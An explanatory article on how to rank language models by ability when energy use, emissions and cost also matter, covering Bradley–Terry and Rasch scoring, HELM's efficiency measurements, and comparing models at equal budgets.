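# Ranking language models by ability when energy, carbon and cost also count

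## Ability, covariates and the units of environmental cost

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer written requests, called prompts. Developers and customers compare models on leaderboards, which are public tables with the best performer at the top. Most leaderboards rank models only by the quality of their answers. People who run or rent a model also pay for its electricity, wait for its replies and sometimes have to account for its emissions. A few evaluation frameworks, such as Stanford University's HELM, record efficiency as well as accuracy.

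A ranking that includes both quality and electricity combines two different kinds of measurement. A meter can record electricity, but statisticians have to infer ability from wins and losses or from right and wrong answers, and the resulting scale has some odd properties.

### From votes to abilities

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known source of wins and losses, a website where visitors type any prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had gathered about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. Fifty models make 1,225 possible pairs, and the site deliberately showed some pairs far more often than others. A model's raw win rate therefore depends partly on which opponents it met, and winning 60% of the time against strong models is more impressive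 than winning 70% of the time against weak ones.

The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by giving every competitor a single number, its ability, written θ (theta). The chance that model i beats model j depends only on the gap between their two numbers:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj)))

Here exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the abilities are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the chance is 1/2. If i leads by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37 and the chance is 1/1.37, or 73%. A lead of 2 gives 88%. The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. (Many leaderboards print chess-style Elo points instead, and 1 logit is about 174 of those.)

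The formula can predict the win rate between two models from their results against a third. In the win rates Chiang and colleagues published from real votes, GPT-4 Turbo beat an older version of GPT-4 in 68% of contests, a lead of 0.75 logits. The older GPT-4 beat Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, in 80%, a lead of 1.39 logits. Adding these leads puts GPT-4 Turbo 2.14 logits ahead of Mistral 7B, so it should win 89% of their contests. It won 90% of the 144 contests between them.

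The formula fits that chain of models, but it need not fit others. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, it cannot describe a situation like rock-paper-scissors, in which each competitor reliably beats one rival and loses to the other. Four models have six pairwise win rates, which the formula must reproduce from only three independent gaps in ability. Using so few gaps helps when votes are scarce, because a contest between two models then also gives information about a third. However, the formula ranks the models in a single order even when the underlying preferences have no such order.

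A computer estimates the abilities by maximum likelihood, searching for the values that make the observed votes most probable. The search fails if, for example, one model has won every contest, because raising that model's ability always improves the fit and so it has no finite estimate. The general condition for finite estimates is that however one splits the models into two groups, some model in each group must have beaten some model in the other. Fang and colleagues credit this condition to a 1957 result by Ford.

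### From test answers to abilities

Many evaluations involve no contest at all. The models answer a fixed set of questions, a benchmark, and a program marks the answers right or wrong. Item response theory (IRT), a family of methods from educational testing, estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Its simplest member is the Rasch model, from 1960, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) set out in their review *Item Response Theory*. With b for the difficulty of question q, it reads:

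P(model i answers q correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − bq)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question in place of the opponent. A model with an ability of 1.2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty −0.8, a 50% chance at difficulty 1.2, and a 27% chance at difficulty 2.2.

Chen and colleagues note that counting correct answers works well when everyone takes the same test, but much less well when different people get different questions. The Rasch model can place groups that answered different questions on one scale, provided that enough questions or test takers overlap.

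Researchers already apply the method to language models. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, had 17 models grade school pupils' short science answers. They fitted an extended Rasch formula to the results, treating each pupil's answer as an item and the experts' label as the right response. When they split the answers into two halves and estimated the models' abilities separately on each, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99 or above on both datasets. When they split the graders instead and re-estimated the answers' difficulties, the correlation was only about 0.79. This gap is unsurprising, since each ability is estimated from a great many answers but each difficulty from at most 17 graders.

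In such a study, "ability" means ability at grading. On Chatbot Arena, it means ability to win votes from the site's visitors. Neither is a general measure of intelligence, and a model could rank high on one and low on the other.

### A scale without a zero

Both formulas contain only differences. If 10 is added to the ability of every model on a voting site, the gaps between models stay the same, and so do the predicted win rates. The same is true on a benchmark if 10 is also added to every difficulty. The gaps between abilities are therefore identifiable, meaning that the data can determine them, but the absolute levels are not, because the data cannot determine where zero lies.

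Analysts choose the zero of the ability scale by convention. Chiang and colleagues set one model's ability to 0. Cong and colleagues set the average ability and the average difficulty to 0. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), a study of how fragile such rankings are, describes adding a constant to every score so that a chosen reference model gets a chosen value.

Ratios of abilities are therefore meaningless. A model at 1.0 is not five times as able as a model at 0.2, because adding 10 to both abilities gives 11.0 and 10.2 without changing the 0.8-logit gap or the corresponding 69% win rate.

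### Three kinds of covariate

Neither formula so far includes energy, price or speed. A covariate is a recorded property that statisticians include in a statistical model alongside ability, and it matters a good deal what the property belongs to.

Some properties belong to the language model itself, such as the emissions from its training, which are the same whatever anyone later asks it. Others belong to a single response, such as the number of seconds it took or the number of tokens (words and word fragments) it contains. A third group belongs to the prompt, such as its language or topic. In the Chatbot Arena data, 77% of the conversations were in English, and the rest were in more than 100 other languages.

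*BTLLasso* (Schauberger and Tutz, 2017) draws the same distinction for paired comparisons in general. In its football data, the market value of a team's players is constant over the season, just as training emissions are constant for a language model. The distance a team runs changes with every match and differs between the two sides, much like the length of a response. The paper's example of the third kind comes from an election survey, where a voter's age describes the person judging rather than any of the parties.

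The three kinds behave differently once they are in the formula:

- **Properties of the model** are hard to separate from ability. If a model performs as though its ability were 1.0, the votes fit equally well with an ability of 1.0 and no effect of training emissions, or with an ability of 0.6 and a bonus of 0.4 for emissions. Fang and colleagues put this generally: covariates that never change from one comparison to the next can be absorbed into the abilities, unless the analyst adds further constraints.
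- **Properties of the response** vary from contest to contest, so an analyst can compare how the same model fares when its answer is long and when it is short. LMArena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, uses an extension of the Bradley–Terry model with such features for its "style-controlled" leaderboards.
- **Properties of the prompt** are the same for both competitors and cancel out of the difference, unless they help one model more than the other. A prompt in Korean changes the odds only if the two models differ in how well they cope with Korean. Schauberger and Tutz accordingly estimate a separate effect of each such property for every competitor.

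The electricity used to produce one answer is a property of that response, but a model's average over thousands of answers is a property of the model and is therefore hard to distinguish from its ability. Whether an analyst should adjust for energy at all depends on whether it is a confounder (something that distorts the score without being part of ability) or a mediator (a step through which the model achieves its result).

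### Watts, watt-hours and grams

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time. One watt for one hour is a watt-hour (Wh), and a thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household bills. Since an hour has 3,600 seconds:

energy in Wh = power in watts × time in seconds / 3,600

If computers drawing 1,200 watts spend 5 seconds on one answer, they use 1,200 × 5 / 3,600, or 1.67 Wh. Servers work on many prompts at once, so the time in the formula should be the answer's share of the machine's time, not the wait that the user sees. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, build their estimates this way, with one time per token for reading the prompt and another for writing the reply. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025)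 finds that the energy of a query grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens the model writes.

Data centres also use electricity for cooling, lighting and power conversion, and the usual measure of that overhead is power usage effectiveness, or PUE. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2026), defines it as the total energy a data centre uses over 12 months divided by the energy its IT equipment uses over the same months. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. At 1.2, the 1.67 Wh above becomes 2.0 Wh. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an average of 1.52 across the facilities in its annual survey, and 1.36 when larger facilities are given more weight. At 1.52, the same answer would use 2.5 Wh.

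An energy figure is therefore of little use without its boundary, the list of what it counts. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) counts the AI chips, their host machines, idle capacity and data-centre overhead, and reports 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant. Counting only the active AI chips would give a smaller figure for the same prompt.

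Multiplying the energy an answer uses by the grid's carbon intensity gives its emissions. Carbon intensity is the weight of carbon dioxide released per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and it depends on how the local grid generates its power. The International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* (2026) puts the 2025 world average at 435 grams, with 170 in the European Union, 530 in China and 695 in India. The 2.0 Wh answer therefore emits about 0.87 grams on the average grid, 0.34 in the EU and 1.39 in India, a fourfold range for the same model and answer. Sources differ on the world average. Down To Earth's *Clean energy meets entire global demand growth as renewables overtake coal* reports a 2025 figure from the think tank Ember of 458 grams of CO2 equivalent, a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

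Training emissions depend on the same quantities. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) gives the usual formula: graphics processor (GPU) hours × power per GPU × PUE × carbon intensity. A million GPU-hours at 700 watts, with a PUE of 1.2 and the world-average grid, use 840,000 kWh and emit about 365 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The same source warns against comparing published training footprints too closely, because no standard method exists.

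### Four invented models

Four invented models, A to D, will serve as the running example. Their figures describe no real system.

| Model | Ability (logits) | Energy per response (Wh) | Chance of beating D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 8 | 73% |
| B | 0.7 | 2 | 67% |
| C | 0.2 | 2.5 | 55% |
| D | 0.0 | 0.4 | – |

The energy figures are averages over many responses and include the data centre's overhead. D's zero in the ability column is a convention and does not mean that D has no ability. The energy column has a true zero, so its ratios are meaningful, and A uses four times as much electricity as B and twenty times as much as D. For a million responses, A would use 8,000 kWh, B 2,000, C 2,500 and D 400.

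The models rank A, B, C, D by ability and D, B, C, A by energy use, from lowest to highest. A leads B by 0.3 logits, enough to win 57% of their contests, but uses 6 Wh more per response. Some users would readily accept the extra energy use, while others would find the difference in quality hard to notice. Should energy use change the ability ranking, and if so, how?

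## How HELM measures efficiency and keeps it apart from accuracy

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), developed at Stanford, was an early and unusually thorough attempt to measure efficiency alongside quality. It recorded the energy and time that models used and reported these figures next to the accuracy scores, but left them out of the rankings.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Until then, developers had mostly chosen their own tests. The average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core tests, and some prominent models had no test in common. The Stanford team raised that average to 96% and gave every model the same questions in the same format, usually preceded by five solved examples.

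HELM calls a test a scenario, meaning a combination of task, subject area and language. The 16 core scenarios include answering questions, summarising news and judging whether a film review is positive. The team wanted seven kinds of metric for each:

- accuracy
- calibration (whether a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time)
- robustness to things like typing errors
- fairness across dialects and social groups
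- bias in the text the model writes
- toxicity in that text
- efficiency

HELM measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of its 16 scenarios and 7 metrics. Some of the other pairs make little sense. For example, a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question has no toxicity to measure.

Earlier benchmarks often measured each concern on a separate dataset, which hides trade-offs. If a model's accuracy and speed are measured on unrelated tests, nobody can tell how fast it ran when it reached that accuracy. To show why this matters, Liang and colleagues give the example of a user who would not want to pay ten times as much for a 0.1% gain in accuracy.

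### Energy and emissions from training

HELM reports the electricity used and carbon dioxide emitted in training. The team used developers' own figures where available. Otherwise, if the team knew the hardware and training time, it applied the usual formula of GPU-hours × power per GPU × PUE × carbon intensity.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 GPUs for 720 hours, and each GPU draws 0.4 kW on average. The GPUs use 288,000 kWh. HELM multiplies this by a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.1 to account for the data centre's overhead, which brings the total to 316,800 kWh. At 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the run emits about 127 tonnes.

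Liang and colleagues expected such estimates to be right only to the order of magnitude. Using Uptime Institute's survey average of 1.52 instead of 1.1, for example, would raise the estimated electricity use of the same run by 38%. When the team did not know where a data centre was, they used the average carbon intensity of the United States, although carbon intensity varies severalfold between grids. For some models, such as those from AI21 Labs, they had too little information for a reliable estimate.

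HELM does not report training time. Few developers published it, and it is a poor measure of the resources used, because a developer can shorten a run by adding GPUs without saving any energy.

### Why response times mislead

The ideal measure of efficiency during inference, when a trained model produces answers, would be the electricity used per request. But in 2022 researchers could reach many of the models only through an API, which accepts prompts and returns answers over the internet, and the companies running the APIs did not disclose their hardware. For these models, outsiders could measure only how long an answer took.

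That time depends on the model, but also on the provider's chips and software and the number of other customers in the queue. Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues (2023), in *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs*, measured how much these other factors matter by repeatedly sending prompts of fixed length to several APIs. An Anthropic model took up to twice as long to respond when they sent many requests at once. Response times for AI21's mid-sized model, J1-Grande, had a standard deviation of about 55% of their average, against roughly 20% for the company's other two models. As a result, J1-Grande was often slower than J1-Jumbo, a model with ten times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

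HELM therefore uses two cleaned-up measures of time.

**Denoised runtime** is the time a model takes on the provider's own hardware and software, without random delays. HELM estimates it by sending prompts of the same length several times and using the fastest result, because queues can only make a response slower. This is roughly the speed a customer can expect when the service isn't busy.

**Idealized runtime** is the time a model would take on the same hardware and software as every other model. HELM uses Nvidia A100 GPUs and a software package called Megatron. Runtime on this setup depends on a model's architecture, such as the number and width of its layers, and not on what the model has learned, so the researchers timed untrained copies built from published descriptions. HELM reports denoised runtimes for all its models, but idealized runtimes only for those whose architecture is public.

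### Reading time and writing time

Timing millions of requests individually on standard hardware would be expensive. HELM instead estimates each one from its length:

total time = F(prompt tokens) + g × output tokens

F is the time the model needs to read a prompt of a given length, and g is the time it needs to write one more token. The two parts behave differently because a model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, but has to write its answer one token at a time, feeding each new token back in before it can produce the next. (Narayanan and colleagues multiply g by the number of output tokens minus one, since the first output token comes out of the reading step.)

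To find F and g, the researchers fix a prompt length, vary the length of the answer and fit a straight line to the resulting times. The line's intercept gives the reading time, and its slope gives g. They repeat this for several prompt lengths, such as 1, 256, 512, 1,024 and 1,536 tokens, and estimate reading times for the lengths in between. Reading time grows roughly in proportion to length for long prompts but not for short ones, which leave much of the GPU's capacity idle. The lines explained more than 99.9% of the variation in time on dedicated hardware and between 92% and 99.7% through the APIs, where times were noisier. The measurements took under two hours for most models.

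Two models from the study, OpenAI's davinci (175 billion parameters) and Anthropic's v4-s3 (52 billion), show what distinguishing denoised from idealized time can reveal. The first two columns of figures are Narayanan and colleagues' estimates, and the last applies their formula to a 100-token answer.

| Model and measure | Reading 512 tokens (s) | Writing each further token (s) | Total for 100 output tokens (s) |
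|---|---|---|---|
| davinci, denoised | 0.045 | 0.030 | 3.0 |
| v4-s3, denoised | 0.193 | 0.057 | 5.8 |
| davinci, idealized | 0.178 | 0.081 | 8.2 |
| v4-s3, idealized | 0.108 | 0.054 | 5.5 |

Davinci answers in about half the time the other model takes when each runs through its company's API, but takes about 50% longer on identical hardware. Its API advantage came from OpenAI's servers, so a leaderboard that ranked the models' efficiency by API response time would put them in the wrong order.

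The researchers can also estimate energy from idealized runtime, since they know what equipment they are using. They multiply the time by the number of GPUs and the power each one draws. In their set-up, davinci needs eight GPUs and v4-s3 needs four. If each GPU draws 400 watts, the 100-token answer uses 7.3 Wh on davinci and 2.4 Wh on v4-s3. Davinci therefore uses three times the energy, although it takes only 50% longer. These figures leave out the data centre's overhead and assume that the GPUs work on one request at a time, so the comparison between the models is more useful than the absolute numbers. The researchers cannot do this calculation with denoised runtime, because nobody outside the company knows how many GPUs were running.

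### Results for ten models

Narayanan and colleagues applied these measures to ten models with between 6 billion and 530 billion parameters. The four HELM tasks they used were classifying film reviews, answering college chemistry questions, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, and classifying clauses in terms of service. For each task, they plotted accuracy against several efficiency measures and marked the Pareto frontier on each plot. A model is on the frontier if no other model is better on one of the two plotted measures and at least as good on the other.

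The davinci model was on the frontier in all four tasks when speed was measured by raw response time, but in none when it was measured by idealized runtime. OpenAI's API was faster than the researchers' standard equipment for 64% of the request sizes they compared, and AI21's was faster for 16%. No other provider's API was faster for any of them.

Simpler substitutes for efficiency did not work well either. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, needs more arithmetic per answer than YaLM, a 100-billion-parameter model from the Russian company Yandex, yet it was sometimes cheaper to run. Narayanan and colleagues partly credit BLOOM's developers, who had searched more carefully for an architecture that runs fast. Nvidia's older V100 chip costs less per hour than the A100, but it has less than half the memory, so a model often needs twice as many of them. Running models on V100s was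 slower and more expensive overall.

HELM also briefly tried ranking the models by a single score. Dividing accuracy by idealized runtime gave each model a similar rank from task to task. Dividing by the logarithm of the runtime, which gives speed less weight, changed the order and moved the 530-billion-parameter model up considerably. Both formulas look reasonable, and the measurements give no reason to prefer either.

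### How HELM ranks models and where efficiency goes

HELM's scenarios have different scoring rules, so their scores are awkward to average. HELM mostly uses mean win rate instead. For each scenario, it calculates the share of the other models that a given model outscores, then averages these shares over all scenarios. A model that outscores 20 of the 29 other models on a scenario gets 20/29, or 0.69. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had the highest mean win rate for accuracy in 2022, above 0.9.

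Liang and colleagues calculated separate win rates for accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias and toxicity, but not for efficiency, because they did not consider a comparison on efficiency alone meaningful. This seems right. A program that instantly returned a blank page would always win such a comparison, and among the four invented models, D would come first simply because it uses the least electricity.

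HELM presents efficiency on a graph of accuracy against denoised runtime, with a point for every model on every scenario. It does not merge its seven metrics into a total score, because it argues that no single way of combining them could suit everyone. For example, a company putting a model on mobile phones should care more about efficiency than others do. The paper does not object to single numbers in general, and compares them to GDP and calorie counts, which are crude but useful.

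Across all 30 models, the graph showed no strong trade-off between accuracy and efficiency. Within a family of models, such as the different sizes of GPT-3, the larger ones were consistently more accurate but took more resources to train and run.

These two findings are compatible because families differed so much. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model was almost as accurate overall as a Microsoft and Nvidia model ten times its size. Liang and colleagues suggest that this was because Anthropic had used human feedback to train its model further to follow instructions. YaLM had 100 billion parameters but an accuracy win rate below 25%, perhaps because much of its training text was in Russian. A buyer could therefore sometimes get more accuracy with less computation by choosing a different company's model, but generally not by choosing a different size from the same company.

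The absence of an overall trade-off is weaker evidence than it sounds. The graph used denoised runtime, which still includes the effects of the provider's engineering, and davinci shows how much that can distort a comparison. The times also depended heavily on the length of each scenario's prompts and answers. Some multiple-choice questions allowed only a one-token answer, so the model spent practically all its time processing the prompt, whereas many models now spend most of their time generating long chains of reasoning before they answer.

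The way a question was presented could change both accuracy and speed. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, Liang and colleagues tried submitting each possible answer separately and listing them all in one prompt. Meta's OPT scored 79.1% and took 0.71 seconds with separate submissions, compared with 30.2% and 0.187 seconds with the list. BLOOM, which is almost the same size and ran on the same infrastructure, was faster with separate submissions, taking 0.075 seconds compared with 0.271 for the list. The team does not explain why the faster method differed between the two models.

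These results cover only models from 2022 and earlier, so they don't show whether today's most accurate models cost more to run.

### Problems with mean win rate

A model's mean win rate depends on which other models are in the table. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2024) concludes from HELM's results for 37 models that the measure is unreliable and easy to game. The top two models, from OpenAI and Cohere, swapped places depending on whether the table included Cohere Medium, a weaker model.

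For example, suppose the invented model A is more accurate than the invented model B on three of five scenarios. If they are the only two models in the table, A has a mean win rate of 60% and B has 40%. B's developer then submits B-mini, which is very slightly less accurate than B on every scenario but still beats A wherever B does.

- A beats both rivals on three scenarios and loses to both on two, so it stays at 60%.
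- B beats one of its two rivals on three scenarios and both of them on the other two. Its average is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) / 5, or 70%.

B now leads, although A's and B's answers have not changed. This can happen without bad intentions, because developers routinely release the same model in several sizes.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these wins would still rank B above A. When every model has met every other equally often, the Bradley–Terry order is the order of total wins, and B has seven to A's six. The problem arises because HELM reduces each scenario to wins and losses and discards the margins, so B gets as much credit for narrowly beating B-mini as it would for a large victory.

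It also makes mean win rate a poor basis for any score that includes energy. If a user decided that 0.1 of win rate was worth 2 Wh, the next batch of submissions could change the difference in performance that 0.1 represented.

The same study found that the ranking depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. Across repeated draws of 16 from HELM's own scenarios, neighbouring models near the top changed places 22% of the time. Treating each dataset as a separate scenario, instead of grouping several together as HELM had, reduced this to 14%. The number of questions mattered much less, and a tenth of them gave nearly the same ranking. A full evaluation of a single model could take more than 4,000 GPU-hours, or about 1,760 kWh at 0.4 kW per GPU and HELM's own PUE, and most of that energy use appears to have been unnecessary.

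### What became of HELM

About a year after the original release, Liang, Mai and colleagues introduced *HELM Lite*, a smaller benchmark that "focuses only on capabilities". They dropped calibration because the probabilities needed to measure it were no longer available for many newer models, and they dropped robustness and fairness because those scores had closely tracked accuracy in the original benchmark. They did not say what became of the efficiency measurements. They kept mean win rate because it allows comparisons across scenarios with different scoring rules, but acknowledged that it means nothing without the full list of models.

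A later leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, also concentrates on the quality of answers. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*, a copy of the project's release notes, lists scenarios including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which test knowledge and reasoning; IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions; and WildBench, which uses requests from real users. By 2026 HELM had more than a dozen leaderboards, each with separate settings listed in *Reproducing Leaderboards* by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which runs HELM.

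HELM Arabic (Stanford CRFM, December 2025) reports a plain average score instead of mean win rate. Its designers switched off the "thinking" mode of models that offer one and excluded models that cannot work without it. Extra reasoning uses more electricity, but it also helps some models answer correctly, so a test without it may understate what those models can do. Earlier in 2025, the group had also added testing based on the Rasch model to HELM.

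The documentation for the general software, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, still lists efficiency first among the aspects the software can measure beyond accuracy. But active development ended when HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. The code and existing results remain available and volunteers will fix serious faults, but the leaderboards will receive no new evaluations. Anyone who wants efficiency measurements for a newer model will have to run them themselves or find them elsewhere.

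## Deciding what role energy or cost plays in the ranking

Whether energy use should change the order of the invented models A to D depends on what the reader of the ranking wants to know. Three questions are common:

- How able is each model with no limit on resources? Someone trying to prove a theorem may not care how much electricity the attempt takes. Energy stays out of the estimate, and the order is A, B, C, D.
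- How able is each model within a stated budget? If responses may use 3 Wh on average, A is too expensive to run as it stands, and B comes first.
- How much is each model worth once its costs are counted? A company that answers a million customers might accept slightly worse replies for a smaller bill. Energy is then a second outcome, reported beside ability, and any single order depends on the exchange rate between the two.

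Some analysts would rather keep one list and "control for" energy by using statistics to remove its effect from the ability scores. Whether that makes sense depends on why energy and scores are related.

If two pupils sit the same exam and one of them is next to a building site, the noise is a confounder. It lowers that pupil's mark but isn't part of what the exam is meant to measure, so a fair examiner would allow for it. If one pupil revised for twenty hours and the other for two, revision is a mediator, because it raised the mark by teaching the pupil the subject. An examiner who deducted the marks gained through revision would be grading how well the pupils might have done without studying.

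### Reasoning tokens as a mediator

Many models write reasoning tokens before they answer, which uses electricity but also helps them answer correctly. Developers often let customers control how much a model reasons with an effort setting, which has levels such as "low", "high" and "max".

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested how the effort setting affects AI agents, which are models that can act through software tools. Each agent attempted 100 simulated office tasks three times. At low effort, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote an average of 751 reasoning tokens per run and passed 20.2% of the time. At max effort, it wrote 42,737 and passed 47.0% of the time. The model and tasks were the same, so the higher setting caused the improvement, through longer reasoning and more steps (47 per run instead of 16). Removing energy's contribution from the max-effort score would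 therefore remove much of what the model achieved.

Models also partly determine how long they reason. In *Latency-Response Theory Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call the length of a model's reasoning an "endogenous, self-determined action", in contrast to a limit imposed from outside. They tested more than 80 open models on four competition mathematics tests, and on all four, more able models tended to reason for longer. Their statistical model uses reasoning length as extra evidence about ability instead of subtracting it from a model's score.

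More reasoning does not always help, though. Barres and colleagues ran nine models at two effort levels and detected a significant rise in the pass rate for only two, Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In earlier tests, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. If extra reasoning produces no extra correct answers, the wasted energy belongs in the energy column, because the ability score already reflects the lack of improvement.

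Comparisons between models are a poor guide to how reasoning affects a single model. On CoworkerBench, GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort averaged 6 reasoning tokens per run and passed 55.1% of the time, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort averaged 41,299 and passed 55.3%. Across all 20 combinations of model and effort, Barres and colleagues found no significant relationship between reasoning tokens and pass rate, even though the effort setting made a large difference to Opus 5.5.

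### The error in "controlling for energy"

The Bradley–Terry formula cannot separate a model's average energy use from its ability, but an analyst could estimate the abilities first and then fit a straight line that predicts ability from energy. Each model's residual is its estimated ability minus the ability the line predicts.

Because energy use varies so widely, it is natural to count it in doublings, using the base-2 logarithm. On this scale 2 Wh is 1, 4 Wh is 2 and 8 Wh is 3. The best-fitting line through the four invented models is:

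predicted ability = 0.258 + 0.217 × log2(energy in Wh)

Each doubling of energy therefore goes with 0.217 logits more ability.

| Model | Ability | log2(energy) | Predicted ability | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.700 | 1.00 | 0.475 | +0.225 |
| A | 1.000 | 3.00 | 0.910 | +0.090 |
| D | 0.000 | −1.32 | −0.030 | +0.030 |
| C | 0.200 | 1.32 | 0.545 | −0.345 |

B overtakes A, and D overtakes C, when the models are ranked by residual. A wins 57% of its contests with B, but if the residuals were abilities, B's lead of 0.135 logits would mean that B wins 53% of them. The adjusted scores predict the wrong winner because they no longer measure the ability to win votes.

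The residual measures how well a model does compared with what the line predicts for its energy use. It can help identify a poor choice such as C, which has a large negative residual and is less able than B despite using more electricity. But a model's residual also depends on which other models are in the table. If C's developer withdraws it, the slope of the line rises to 0.233 and the residuals become +0.108 for B, −0.050 for D and −0.058 for A. A, the most able model, now ranks last, even though there are no new votes or energy measurements.

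Controlling for cost is even harder to defend when ability affects cost. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at several effort levels in September 2026. With the standard test software, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

| Effort | Score | Total cost |
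|---|---|---|
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 |

More effort made the whole test cheaper, because the model solved games in fewer moves and so made fewer requests. A line fitted to these four results slopes downwards, with higher scores at lower cost. Controlling for cost would therefore give the max setting less credit because it played efficiently.

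### Testing at equal budgets

A better way to compare models on equal terms is to set a budget before the test, run each model at the best setting that fits within it, and rank the results. The scores then need no adjustment because they already measure ability within that budget.

CoworkerBench's published costs show how budgets could change a ranking, although the benchmark did not set any. The table below shows five of its eleven models, each at the setting with the highest pass rate among the settings whose average cost per run is within budget.

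| Model | Up to $0.50 per run | Up to $1.50 per run | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 55.1% (low) | 55.1% (low) | 68.2% (max) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 48.7% (low) | 57.3% (max) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 55.3% (high) | 55.3% (high) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% (low) | 20.2% (low) | 47.0% (max) |
| Hy4 | 32.3% (high) | 32.3% (high) | 32.3% (high) |

Hy4, at $0.16 per run, beats Opus 5.5 under either budget but loses to it when there is no limit. On a leaderboard with only one entry for Opus 5.5, listing either 20.2% or 47.0% would hide this reversal. The average of the two, 33.6%, is not the score for any setting a customer can select.

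Each effort setting should therefore have its own entry, with its own ability estimate and cost. But if the leaderboard ranks by mean win rate, several entries for one model could distort the rankings, as near-duplicates could in HELM. Ranking by average score is safer.

GPT-6.2 Astra was tested at two settings, low at $0.43 per run and max at $2.28. A user with $1.50 to spend per run could mix them. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) points out that choosing at random between two agents can give, on average, any combination of cost and accuracy on the straight line between them. Sending 58% of tasks to the max setting and the rest to low would cost $1.50 per run on average, with an expected pass rate of 62.7%. That puts GPT-6.2 Astra well ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, although the two look tied in the table.

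These budgets apply to the average run, so an individual run could cost much more. A strict limit that stopped every run at $1.50 might give different results, particularly for models with high costs on a few hard tasks. Telling the models about the limit beforehand could also change the results, since they might approach the tasks differently.

The unit of the budget also affects how models compare. In *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis compared GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks, both at max effort. It found that GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens, but each token cost 2.5 times as much. The total costs were about the same, and GPT-6 Astra scored 2 points higher. The two models are therefore nearly level on an equal dollar budget, but on an equal token budget GPT-6 Astra could attempt about three times as many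 tasks. Neither comparison shows which model used less electricity.

Testing every setting is expensive. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* reports that running that one entry through the firm's main set of tests cost $3,013. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of roughly $800 for running one agent on eight of the benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. An evaluator with limited funds could test the lowest and highest settings first, then test the settings in between only for models whose scores differ a lot between the two.

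### What current leaderboards do

Artificial Analysis ranks models by its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test scores. The version that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions, and none to cost. Entry names include the effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, which used an earlier version of the index, listed Claude Opus 5 (max) and Claude Opus 5 (xhigh) separately, in the top two places.

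Artificial Analysis reports the average cost per task beside its index, as a second outcome. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Sol a score of 57, on par with GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of Astra's cost per task. The main ranking shows the two models as equals, which is only helpful to a buyer with no limit on resources.

Scores and costs are comparable only within one version of the index. GPT-6 Astra (max) scored 61 on the version in use in September 2026 and 57 on the October version because the firm had changed the tests.

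ARC Prize plots each system's score against its cost per task. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* draws a line through the points for one model at different effort levels, so readers can see how score and cost change as effort increases. This is a good way to show a model that has no single cost or score.

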